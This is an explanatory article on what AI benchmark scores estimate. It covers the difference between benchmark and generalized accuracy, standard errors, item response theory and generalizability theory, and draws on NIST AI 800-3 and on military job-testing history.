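# How task sampling determines what capability benchmarks estimate

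## What does a benchmark score estimate?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI systems, together with a rule for scoring the results. A task is anything a system attempts that gets its own score, such as a multiple-choice question, a bug to fix in a program or an hour of simulated office work. The benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that the system solves. For example, GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and a score of 78% means that the model answered 78% of them correctly.

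Developers, buyers and governments use a benchmark score to judge how a model will do on tasks it hasn't been given yet. Hardly anyone needs its answers to the benchmark questions themselves, which already have an answer key. Whether the score is a good guide to new tasks depends on how they relate to the tasks in the benchmark.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to research funding by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA had paid for ambitious AI projects that fell far short of their promises, and its staff struggled to tell whether the field had made any progress. In the late 1980s the agency adopted the Common Task Framework, which has three parts: a narrowly stated problem, public data for building a system, and unseen data for grading it. Researchers now draw much broader conclusions from such scores, for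 example that a whole field is advancing or that language models have general capabilities. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that each of these conclusions requires its own assumptions in addition to the score.

### Three quantities behind one percentage

An *estimand* is the quantity that someone hopes to learn by computing a number. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) borrow the idea from international guidelines for clinical trials. They say an evaluator must decide on the metric, the population of cases it should describe, how to acquire data (including what to do about missing or mislabelled cases) and how to summarise the results. They complain that machine-learning evaluators too often compute a benchmark score without saying what wider quantity it estimates.

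A benchmark score could estimate at least three quantities. The first is *benchmark accuracy*, a system's expected score on exactly the tasks in the benchmark. Many AI systems answer with some randomness, so the expected score is the average over endless repetitions of the same test. The second is *generalized accuracy*, the expected score over the *universe of tasks*, meaning all the tasks that would have been equally acceptable in the benchmark. If a chemist writes 100 exam questions to a certain brief, the universe contains every question that would meet that brief. The third is performance in the *target domain*, the real-world tasks that a claim is about, such as helping that chemist in the laboratory. The target domain may coincide with the universe of tasks, or the two may barely overlap.

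Opinion pollsters can draw a random sample because they have a *sampling frame*, a list such as an electoral register. For a benchmark, the frame would be an explicit list of tasks or a rule that generates them, such as a program that fills new numbers into arithmetic problems. When a panel of experts thinks up hard questions, there is no frame, so the population of tasks that the benchmark represents has to be assumed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, openly asks readers to imagine that the questions came at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population.

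### Generalization and extrapolation

Researchers in educational testing have dealt with the same gap for decades. Michael Kane, a theorist of test validity, argued in 2013 that anyone who uses a standardized test score makes at least three inferences. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) applies them to language tests. *Scoring* goes from a performance to a score. *Generalization* goes from the score on these tasks to the score the person would get across the universe of similar tasks. *Extrapolation* goes from that expected score to the target domain. For example, a student's score on 30 questions about recorded lectures describes performance on those questions. Inferring that the student would do as well on another form of the test is generalization, and inferring that the student can follow lectures at a university abroad is extrapolation.

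Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for each step when the test-taker is a machine-learning model. The law of large numbers justifies generalization if the test data are independent of the model (developers have not trained on them, for instance) and the tasks are independent draws from a single distribution, provided there are enough of them. No similar theorem supports extrapolation. It requires that performance stay stable across the other problems and kinds of data that matter for the claim, and that scores on one metric carry information about scores on others. An evaluator can check these requirements only by looking at those other problems.

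ImageNet is a benchmark that asks models to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, though their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of photographs were produced. They doubted that overfitting to the old test set was the cause, because the drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models, which had had longer to adapt to the old images. Although they tried to sample from the same universe of photographs, they had apparently sampled from a slightly different one.

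Adding more tasks of the same kind to a benchmark does not show whether its scores extrapolate to other kinds of task. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a benchmark of legal questions that come with the relevant text attached. A high score fits the descriptions "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering questions about a text it has been given" equally well. The two descriptions agree on every task in the benchmark, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law and comparing sources. Another thousand questions written to the same template would not show which description is right. Reynolds also warns that adding a second study may not solve the problem. A law firm may test a reviewed, search-assisted version of the model on its own cases and get a sound result, but that result may not use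 the benchmark score at all, in which case the two studies do not combine into a single inference.

### A worked example

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same task and solves 70 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. A second run would produce the same 70 successes so, grading mistakes aside, this figure needs no error bar.

If the 100 tasks were drawn at random from their universe, the score is only an estimate of generalized accuracy, because another draw could have contained a few more or fewer tasks that this model can solve. Miller's formula for the standard error, the typical size of that fluctuation, is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. Here it gives √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 9 points, to either side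 of the score, so it runs from 61% to 79%. All of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, since the model's result on any given task never varies. Halving the standard error would take 400 tasks.

The formula is an approximation that works best with many tasks. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracy and counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 tasks, the nominal 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the older Wilson interval, which runs from about 60% to 78% for 70 successes in 100. The correction is small in that case, but the simple formula breaks down at the extremes. For a model that fails every task, it gives an interval of zero width.

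Standard errors are harder to estimate when tasks are related. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Which figure is right depends on the population the score is meant to describe, so an evaluator has to define that population before choosing a formula. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), a paper on the statistics of grouped data, shows that two different standard errors from the same data can both be correct. The larger one assumes that the population includes groups missing from the sample. An evaluator using DROP therefore needs the larger figure only if the score is meant to describe performance on passages in general, rather than on these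 588.

No formula gives an interval for the target domain. Suppose that 80 of the 100 benchmark tasks were short and 20 were long, and that the model solved 68 of the short ones and 2 of the long ones, but that the work the buyer has in mind is 20% short tasks and 80% long ones. If the success rates of 85% and 10% carried over unchanged, the model would solve 25% of that work, far below the interval of 61% to 79%. An evaluator who knew the true mix could correct for it by reweighting the score. But real tasks also differ from the benchmark tasks in ways that nobody has listed or measured, and the standard error reflects none of them.

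### NIST AI 800-3

The terms "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" come from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. The paper defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. It uses data from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (a test of knowledge in many languages).

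Most language models, unlike the one in the worked example, do not answer a given task the same way every time, and this is where the two estimands need different arithmetic. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give the variance of an average score when a model attempts each of n tasks k times:

(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

Here μ is the generalized accuracy, and σ² measures how much the model's chance of success varies from task to task. The left-hand term comes from inconsistent results on the same task and shrinks towards zero with more attempts per task. The right-hand term comes from the draw of tasks, so more attempts don't reduce it. In an example Miller works through, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and repeated attempts can remove at most two thirds of the variance. For 100 such tasks, the standard error of generalized accuracy is 5 points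 with one attempt per task and never falls below 2.9. The standard error of benchmark accuracy starts at about 4.1 points and approaches zero as attempts increase.

Evaluators often average the scores and divide the standard deviation by √n without choosing which accuracy to estimate. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The correct intervals for benchmark accuracy are narrower because they exclude the variation that comes from sampling the questions. As a result, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

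Suppose a second model, as consistent in its answers as the one that solved 70 tasks, solves 64 of the same 100. The first model is better by 6 points on these tasks, and testing both on them again would not change that. In this example, the first model solved 16 tasks that the second failed, and the second solved 10 that the first failed. The interval for the difference over the universe, computed from the task-by-task differences as Miller advises, then runs from about −4 to +16 points. A fresh set of tasks could easily put the second model ahead, even though the first is better on these 100. Readers of a leaderboard that lists 70 above 64 cannot tell whether the ranking is meant to cover only these tasks or the whole universe.

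The other half of the NIST work recommends a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates an ability for every AI model and a difficulty for every task together, treating the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. Because all the models' answers help to estimate how hard each task is, this method can get more information from the same data. In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, it produced much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as plain averaging, with narrower intervals. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler, related linear model, in which a score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the AI model, an effect of the task's group, an effect of the task and a remainder. The group and task effects follow normal distributions.

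NIST acknowledges that mixed models get this extra precision by assuming more about the data than averaging does. It claims the gain only for models that are "well specified" and adds that the models offer some ways to check the assumptions. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, Future Ethics' short guide to the work, says the method is suitable when the benchmark is not very large, when many AI models are tested on it, or when the evaluator wants to know the difficulty of single tasks or the sources of variation.

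A mixed model splits the variance of the results into variance between tasks and variance within them, a simple case of the decomposition used in generalizability theory. BIG-Bench Hard includes a family of word problems about simple tables, "Penguins in a Table", and another about whether arguments are valid, "Formal Fallacies". A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the table problems, their results were fairly consistent between attempts at the same problem but differed widely from one problem to another. Their results on the fallacies varied more between attempts and less between problems. To get a more precise estimate, an evaluator would therefore do well to write new table problems, while repeated attempts would help relatively more on the fallacies.

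In the difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. If different questions are hard for people and for models, a person's sense that an untried task is about as hard as the ones in the benchmark is poor evidence that a model would do about as well on it.

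Neither of NIST's two estimands covers tasks outside the universe. Generalized accuracy concerns tasks similar to those in the benchmark, but statistical analysis cannot determine how similar a task must be to count. It also cannot turn a convenience sample, made up of tasks that were easy to collect or score, into a random sample.

### When the claim is that a model cannot do something

A rough answer to this question is enough for many purposes. A buyer choosing between two models needs to know only which is better, and on ImageNet the ranking of models held when a new test set lowered every score. Rankings are often more stable than scores, but they can change too. Binette and Reiter show that the mix of tasks in a benchmark can determine which of two language models scores higher.

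A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends on the absolute level of performance in the target domain, which did not carry over on ImageNet. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that can complete more than 20% of the steps in some harmful project, and a model solves 12 of 100 test tasks. Its benchmark accuracy is below the limit. If the tasks were drawn at random, so is its generalized accuracy, because the simple interval runs from about 6% to 18%. But the promise concerns the steps of the harmful project, and the model may do better on those than on the test tasks. ImageNet scores fell on the new data, but nothing guarantees that direction. If the benchmark tasks happen to be harder for the model than the real steps, the benchmark will underestimate the dangerous capability.

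It is far easier to show that a model can complete a dangerous task than to show that it cannot. If the model completes the task under test, benchmark accuracy is sufficient evidence that it can. The claim that a model cannot do such things concerns tasks outside the test, so it depends on both generalization and extrapolation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the particular test examples and on the prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform certain dangerous tasks. Developers need such proofs for their safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the 6% to 18% interval but would not make those tasks any more like the harmful project.

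## Is a benchmark a sample of tasks or a measure of an underlying ability?

The interval from 6% to 18% is valid only if the 100 test tasks were drawn at random from a universe of tasks. Test theorists have long disagreed about whether a test needs to be a sample of anything.

Suppose a dictionary lists 50,000 words and a teacher wants to know how many of them a student understands. The teacher picks 50 words at random, and the student knows 30 of them. The best estimate is that the student knows 60% of the dictionary, or 30,000 words, with a 95% interval from about 23,000 to 37,000. Another teacher only wants to know which of two students has the larger vocabulary. Words that both students know, or that neither knows, don't help with this. So this teacher picks 50 words of medium difficulty that people with large vocabularies tend to know and people with small ones don't. This test will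 probably rank students more accurately than 50 random words would, but a score of 60% on it no longer means that a student knows 60% of the dictionary.

The teacher with the random words is applying *domain sampling* theory, which treats a test as a sample from a universe of tasks (often called a domain) and the score as an estimate of what share of those tasks a person can do. The teacher with the hand-picked words is applying *latent-trait* theory, which treats each task as an indicator of an ability that nobody can observe directly, so a test-maker may choose whichever tasks reveal most about that ability. People read AI benchmark scores in both ways, usually without saying which.

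### Domain sampling

The psychologist Robert Tryon made the case for domain sampling in 1957. Earlier theories of test reliability assumed that a test had "parallel" forms, equal in difficulty and in the spread of their scores, which real tests seldom have. Tryon showed that the usual reliability formulas follow from the weaker assumption that the parts of a test are a sample from a larger domain of behaviour, and that the score estimates what the person would get on the whole domain.

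Six years later Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser argued that anyone who worries about the reliability of a score wants to generalize from it to some wider class, or universe, of observations, and that one score belongs to several such universes. An essay mark could be used to estimate the student's marks on other topics, on other days or from other examiners, and it may estimate one of these well and another poorly. Their work grew into generalizability theory, which separates these sources of error. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, explains that the theory replaces the "true score" of older theories with a "universe score" because people may want to generalize to different universes. NIST's generalized accuracy is a universe score for the universe of tasks.

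In 1968 Wells Hively and two colleagues showed how to define such a universe exactly. For tests of school arithmetic they wrote *item forms*, templates that generate every task in a domain. An item form has a fixed part, some blanks and a rule for what may go into each blank. For subtraction with borrowing, the form could be "A − B = ?", where both numbers have two digits and A has the larger tens digit but the smaller units digit. This form generates 1,620 problems. If a program draws 20 of them at random, a pupil's score estimates the share of the 1,620 that the pupil can solve, with a margin of error that can be calculated because the draw was random.

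Item forms are harder to write for less regular work. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of job tests in the US armed forces, includes a template for electronics repair modelled on Hively's work. The template has blanks for the diagnostic data, the product, the conditions, the faulty part and the scoring method. It makes clear which tasks belong to the domain, but somebody still has to list the products and faults.

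### Loevinger's objection and the replies

In 1965 the psychologist Jane Loevinger objected that test tasks are never drawn at random, because people compose them. The usual standard error assumes a random draw from a definite population, and without a sampling frame there is no such population. The objection doesn't apply to tasks generated from item forms, but most benchmarks aren't built that way.

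McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, defends the task domain as the foundation of most test theory but concedes much of this. Even when the domain is clearly defined, writing tasks is unlike sampling individuals from a population. McDonald suspects that writers produce their best tasks first, and that later tasks are weaker, belong less clearly to the domain and begin to fall into sub-topics. Some domains also run out of tasks. Beethoven wrote only nine symphonies, so a test on their keys can't grow for long, though Haydn's 104 may be close enough to an infinite supply. If McDonald is right about the order in which people write tasks, a benchmark that grows from 100 tasks to 400 may also come to sample a slightly different domain. The formula used to calculate that this growth halves the standard error doesn't account for such a change.

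Cornfield and Tukey had already answered Loevinger in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials* (1956), where they faced the same problem in laboratory science. A geneticist who experiments on one strain of fruit fly usually wants conclusions about all fruit flies, or even other insects, although the statistics cover only that strain. Cornfield and Tukey compared the whole inference to a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island. The first span is statistical and leads from the data to the island, which stands for cases like the ones observed, while the second leads from the island to the far bank and rests on knowledge of the subject. Researchers have some choice about where the island lies. A more varied experiment brings it closer to the far bank but often weakens the statistical span.

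The standard error of a benchmark score describes uncertainty about the set of tasks that the same writers might have produced under the same brief. An evaluator can report it, provided that nobody takes it for the uncertainty about the target domain. A wider interval can be worth accepting in exchange for more varied tasks. Once the evaluator allows for differences between sources, a hundred tasks from ten sources may well give a less precise score than a hundred variations on one template and still be better evidence about real work.

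Michael Kane, the theorist behind the steps of scoring, generalization and extrapolation, gave another reply in 1982. In Kane's model, the universe is part of what an attribute means. Calling someone a good reader is a claim about that person's average result over a range of texts and occasions, and a measurement is valid to the extent that it comes close to this average. On this view, the test-maker has to define the universe clearly enough to tell which observations belong to it, but doesn't have to list them all. The test-maker also has to argue that the chosen tasks don't differ systematically from the universe. The model also explains how a test can become more reliable but less valid. If test-makers fix one format and one time limit, scores agree better with one another, but they all share whatever error the fixed format introduces.

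### Choosing tasks for military job tests

In the 1980s the US armed services had to choose a few tasks to represent a whole job. They needed to measure job performance to find out whether their entrance test predicted it. Their researchers built hands-on tests, in which an examiner watches a soldier carry out a task and marks each step "go" or "no go". A military job could involve as many as 800 tasks, but six to eight hours of testing left room for only 15 to 30.

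Most of the researchers let job experts choose the tasks. They argued that the test had room for so few tasks that a random draw could easily miss essential parts of the job, and that officials would reject a test that didn't look like the job. They also thought it unwise to leave the selection of dangerous, lengthy or expensive tasks to chance. Advocates of random selection answered that people can make statements about the whole job with a known margin of error only if every task has a known chance of selection. They also distrusted the experts, who may picture the job as it was when they last supervised it. Army and Navy panels did disagree substantially about which tasks were important.

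The National Research Council committee that advised the project preferred stratified random sampling, in which experts divide the job into content areas and tasks are drawn at random from each area. It preferred this method partly because it wanted scores that show how competent a soldier is, not just how the soldier compares with others. Policymakers have to decide what level of performance keeps the forces ready, and the services needed scores that could inform that decision. By its own account, the committee argued for such scores "largely unsuccessfully".

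The Marine Corps drew tasks at random. Its infantry job had 13 duty areas, such as land navigation and the grenade launcher, and the more important areas got more of the four hours available. Within an area, subtasks that involved more kinds of behaviour were more likely to be selected, and the draw continued until the time ran out. The scoring then counted every selected subtask in an area equally, which gave subtasks with many behaviours extra weight in the results. An analyst who knows the chances of selection can correct for this by reweighting, but that correction isn't possible when experts choose the tasks.

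The committee used the Navy's test for radio operators to measure the effect of expert choice. Staff and supervisors had reduced 500 tasks to a list of 124, and radiomen and their supervisors had rated every task on the list. The committee compared the 22 tasks that experts chose with what a random draw from the list would be expected to give. On average, 60% of radiomen had performed a chosen task, compared with 36% for the whole list. That gap is about five standard errors, and the committee treated anything beyond two as unrepresentative. The gap was still more than three standard errors when compared with a random draw within content areas. However, the chosen tasks were close to the list's average in importance to the mission, and they were slightly less complicated. The committee explained that frequent tasks come to mind easily, which makes a test full of them seem representative.

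This comparison was possible only because the Navy had a list of tasks with ratings for each, and most AI benchmarks have no such sampling frame. Even the Navy's list was incomplete, because before choosing any tasks, the services had removed many that they couldn't test safely or cheaply. The committee gives the example of a grenade-launcher test that covers everything except whether the soldier can hit the target. Random selection from the remaining tasks can't fill this gap, and AI evaluators have the same problem when the step they care about most is too dangerous to test.

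To reconcile the two camps, the committee suggested that a computer draw many random samples and discard the unrepresentative ones. Experts could then veto up to, say, 10% of the remainder, and one of the rest would be picked at random. In principle this procedure still has a margin of error, although the committee admitted that the margin's exact form might be hard to determine.

### The latent-trait view

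The services' researchers also argued that hand-picking moderately difficult tasks would spread soldiers' scores out more, which might make them correlate better with the entrance test. This argument did not depend on the tasks representing the job, and the committee warned that if they were unrepresentative, the higher correlation might not be correct. But choosing tasks this way makes sense for someone who wants to compare people on a single ability.

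If every task in a domain reflects the same ability, results on any few tasks carry information about all the others. McDonald quantifies this with a reliability coefficient called omega, the squared correlation between the average score on a test and the average score over the whole domain. When all the tasks reflect a single ability, an analyst can calculate omega without assuming that the tasks in the test are representative of the unwritten ones.

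*Item response theory* is the standard mathematical form of the latent-trait view. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability P that a particular model solves a particular task:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, P, the model's chance of solving the task, is 50%. The parameter a is the task's *discrimination*, which controls how steeply P rises with ability. If a model's ability is one unit above a task's difficulty, P is 73% when a = 1 and 88% when a = 2. The scale has no natural zero, so analysts often set the models' mean ability to 0 and the standard deviation of their abilities to 1.

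A task's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of solving the task and a measures how sharply that probability rises with ability. If a = 2, a task whose difficulty matches the model's ability has an information value of 1. If the task is two units easier, the model solves it 98% of the time, so a success adds little information, and the value drops to 0.07. It takes about fourteen such tasks to learn as much as from one well-matched task. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so 25 well-matched tasks give a standard error of 0.2. An *adaptive test* therefore chooses each new task to be as informative as possible, given the answers so far.

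These calculations rest on three assumptions:

- *One dimension*: a single number θ describes everything about the model that matters for these tasks.
- *Local independence*: once θ is known, success on one task carries no further information about success on another. Several questions about the same passage easily break this rule.
- *Stable task parameters*: a and b are the same for every model, including models that played no part in estimating them.

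The meaning of P is open to dispute. Holland (1990) contrasts a "stochastic subject" interpretation, in which P is the chance that one test-taker solves the task on a given attempt, with a random-sampling interpretation, in which P is the share of test-takers of equal ability who would solve it. Repeated trials are hard to interpret with people because they remember the question, but an evaluator can run a language model on the same task a thousand times from a fresh start. If the model always gives the same answer, P cannot describe chance in its behaviour and can only describe a population of models, which the evaluator has to specify.

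### Do AI models fit the theory?

Early attempts to use these methods on language models were discouraging. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) divided 70 models into the 14 strongest and the weaker ones, then measured how well each task separated better models from worse ones within each group. Tasks that separated the weaker models well often failed to separate the strongest. The results for the two groups agreed more closely when the models were split at random.

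Part of the explanation is that all the weaker models failed some tasks, which made those tasks seem useless even though they separated the strong models. This is consistent with the two-parameter formula, in which a task can discriminate sharply at an ability level that no weak model reaches. But the discrimination of such a task can't be estimated from weak models' results.

Madaan and colleagues also tested tinyBenchmarks, which uses item response theory to pick 100 tasks to stand in for a large benchmark, and wrote of the "false promise of item response theory" for language models. Across training runs that differed only in their random seed, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on all 10,042 tasks in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but more than 2 points on the 100 selected tasks. When they compared the 70 models in pairs, using the selected tasks instead of the full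 benchmark reversed up to 12% of the comparisons.

Some of that extra noise would affect any test with 100 tasks instead of 10,042. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) compared tinyBenchmarks more fairly, with 100 random tasks, and found that it was still noisier. They blamed this on giving every model the same tasks. Their own method, Fluid Benchmarking, is an adaptive test. They estimated each task's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then tested six other models at several stages of training, choosing the tasks again each time.

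The results below are for benchmarks of 100 tasks each. Fluctuation is the total movement of the score from one stage of training to the next, relative to the overall gain. Rank error is how far off the score was when used to predict a model's rank on another benchmark of the same skill.

| Method | Fluctuation | Rank error |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks, plain accuracy | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| Random tasks, estimated ability | 17.8 | 10.6 |
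| Adaptive tasks, estimated ability | 6.1 | 8.7 |

Estimating ability instead of accuracy produced most of the improvement in prediction, while choosing tasks adaptively produced most of the improvement in stability. With 500 tasks, the advantage in prediction over plain accuracy was smaller, at 8.3 against 9.1. The adaptive test also avoided tasks with wrong answer keys, since these tend to do a poor job of separating stronger models from weaker ones. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

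These results answer much of the 2024 criticism, but the method still depends on the models that supplied the calibration data. Every task that none of those models solved gets the same maximum difficulty, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Because a stronger model quickly reaches these tasks, Hofmann and colleagues advise regular updates with new results. This limitation matters most for the newest and strongest models, whose dangerous capabilities are of most concern.

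Hofmann and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, because a single ability for all six had worked worse. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) directly examined the assumption that a single ability is enough. They compared six possible arrangements of hidden abilities, using results for more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They chose an arrangement with one general ability that affects every task, plus a specific ability for each benchmark. It scored 0.95 at predicting answers they had held back, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 for a single general ability.

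So a single number summarizes much of a model's performance, and this general ability rises reliably with model size. Yet Hardy and colleagues call the assumption of a single dimension "untenable". One reason to believe them is that training can move specific abilities in opposite directions, which no single θ can describe. Instruction tuning was associated with a much higher specific ability on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and a lower one on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories.

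Local independence also failed. With every arrangement of hidden abilities that Hardy and colleagues tried, results on some pairs of tasks remained related after they accounted for those abilities. The flexible arrangements still fitted well when they randomly reshuffled tasks between benchmarks, so the boundaries between benchmarks explain only part of the pattern. An analysis that ignores this dependence between tasks usually overstates the information in the test and makes the error bars on ability too narrow.

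The 4,000 models are not independent either, because many are variants or mergers of a few base models. The later steps of the analysis correct for this, but the search for hidden abilities does not, so the best-fitting arrangement may partly reflect the most common model families.

When Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by general ability, the order broadly matched the leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top 10%. A leaderboard can therefore separate strong models from weak ones fairly well and still be a poor guide to which leading model is best.

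### Which claims need which theory

An evaluator can rely on latent-trait theory to claim that one model is generally more able than another. The tasks then need not represent any universe of tasks, as long as they reflect the ability and separate the models. Shavelson calls this kind of comparison a relative decision and illustrates it with invented data on five soldiers who load, unjam and unload a revolver. The three tasks took different lengths of time, but soldiers who were quick at one were also quick at the others, so any one task would identify the fastest soldier. Estimating how long a soldier typically takes is an absolute decision, and the estimate depends heavily on which tasks the examiner picks.

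The claim that a model can do a certain share of some kind of work is also absolute, and it needs domain sampling. Tasks picked for how informative they are can give the wrong percentage. In experiments by Madaan and colleagues, the models trained from scratch solved about 40% of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but 46% of the 100 tasks that tinyBenchmarks had selected from it. A statistical correction lowered the estimate to 42%. The raw percentage means even less in an adaptive test, because a well-matched test gives every model tasks that it solves about half the time.

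An evaluator can convert an ability into a percentage by averaging P over all the tasks in the universe. Suppose that a model's ability is 0 and that a = 1 for every task. If half the tasks have difficulty −1 and half have difficulty +1, the model solves 73% of the easier ones and 27% of the harder ones, or 50% overall. If 80% of the tasks are harder ones, the same model solves only 36%. The evaluator therefore needs to know how difficulty is distributed in the universe, and the obvious way to find out is to sample tasks from it. NIST's mixed model combines the two theories in this way and also needs a representative sample.

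Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards once a model can complete 20% of the steps in a harmful project. This threshold is a share of tasks, so the model's position on an ability scale cannot establish whether it has crossed the threshold. A developer might instead argue that a new model is no more capable than an older one that has done no harm. That argument only ranks the models, so it doesn't need representative tasks, but it must rank them by the dangerous ability itself. In Hardy and colleagues' data, instruction tuning was associated with slightly lower general ability but a sharply higher specific ability to follow instructions. A new model could likewise rank below the old one in general ability and above it in the skill that makes it dangerous.

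## How does generalizability theory separate the sources of error in a score?

When one model solves 35 of 50 tasks and another solves 31, the first may be better across the whole universe of tasks. The benchmark may also happen to include a few tasks that suit the first model, or that model may have been lucky with some of its answers. Generalizability theory uses the results of several models on the same tasks to estimate how large each of these influences usually is. An evaluator can then calculate how much more reliable the scores would be with more tasks or more attempts at each task.

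Classical test theory divides a score into a true score and a single error term. Someone who knows only the total error can't tell whether to write new tasks or run the existing ones again. Lee Cronbach, a founder of generalizability theory, recalled in 2004 that test theorists began to write generally about sampling tasks as well as people only after a 1955 paper by Frederic Lord. *Educational Measurement* (2026), the current edition of a standard handbook, quotes him.

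### Four effects in one score

Suppose that several models attempt the same tasks, and that each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. The models are the *object of measurement*, meaning what the scores describe. A *facet* is a condition of testing that could have been different. This example has two facets, the task and the run (a single attempt by one model at one task). The theory writes each score as a sum:

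score = grand mean + model effect + task effect + model-by-task effect + run effect

For one failed attempt, the sum could look like this:

| Part of the score | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Grand mean | 0.67 | Models solve 67% of all tasks on average |
| Model effect | +0.10 | This model solves 77% |
| Task effect | −0.30 | Models solve this task only 37% of the time |
| Model-by-task effect | +0.23 | The averages suggest 47% for this model on this task, but it succeeds 70% of the time |
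| Run effect | −0.70 | The model failed this time, scoring 0 instead of 0.70 |
| Score | 0 | |

Each kind of effect averages to zero over the whole universe, and its variance is called a *variance component*. The rest of this example uses four made-up but plausible components.

The model component, 0.010, is the variance that the models' average scores would have if an evaluator could run each model on every task in the task universe an unlimited number of times. Its square root is 0.10, so models typically lie about 10 percentage points from the mean. A ranking should reflect these lasting differences.

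The task component is the variance between tasks after averaging each task's scores over all models. Its value is 0.090, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.30, so the tasks differ a good deal in difficulty.

The model-by-task component, 0.050, measures how far a model's chance of success on a particular task departs from what the model's average and the task's average predict. It is large when different tasks favour different models, for example because one model was trained on a lot of code in an obscure programming language and another on none.

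The run component, 0.070, measures how much results vary when the same model repeats the same task. If a model solves a task with probability P, this variance is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. The run component is the average of this variance over all pairs of model and task.

The formula from Zhang and colleagues needed results from only one model to separate the error due to inconsistent answers from the error due to which tasks were sampled. But with only one model, an evaluator can't tell whether a task is hard for all models or just for that one. Results from other models let the evaluator distinguish these two kinds of difficulty, which matters because they affect rankings differently.

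### Estimating the components

A *G-study*, or generalizability study, estimates the variance components from a table of results. The easiest design to analyse is *crossed*, meaning that every model attempts every task. Suppose that 20 models attempt 50 tasks twice each. The evaluator starts with the run component and works upwards, each time subtracting the variance that comes from sources already estimated:

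1. Two runs by the same model on the same task differ only by chance. The average variance within these pairs estimates the run component, 0.070.
2. The evaluator averages each pair of runs, removes the model and task effects, and takes the variance of the remainder. This should be about 0.085. Averaging two runs leaves 0.070/2 = 0.035 of run variance in it, so the model-by-task component is 0.050.
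3. The variance of the 50 task averages should be about 0.094. Each average covers only 20 models, which accounts for 0.085/20 ≈ 0.004. The other 0.090 is the task component.
4. The variance of the 20 model averages should be about 0.0117. Each covers only 50 tasks, which accounts for 0.085/50 = 0.0017. The other 0.010 is the model component.

Textbooks multiply each of these variances by the number of scores behind each average and call the product a mean square, so the procedure is called *expected mean squares*. With real data, the subtraction can produce a negative estimate when a variance component is close to zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay grading, follows the usual practice of replacing such estimates with zero.

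If each model attempts each task only once, step 1 is impossible, and the model-by-task and run components merge into a single component of 0.120. The textbook chapter *Reliability*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that a single result can't show whether a model has a special aptitude for a task or made a lucky guess, so telling them apart requires repeated attempts.

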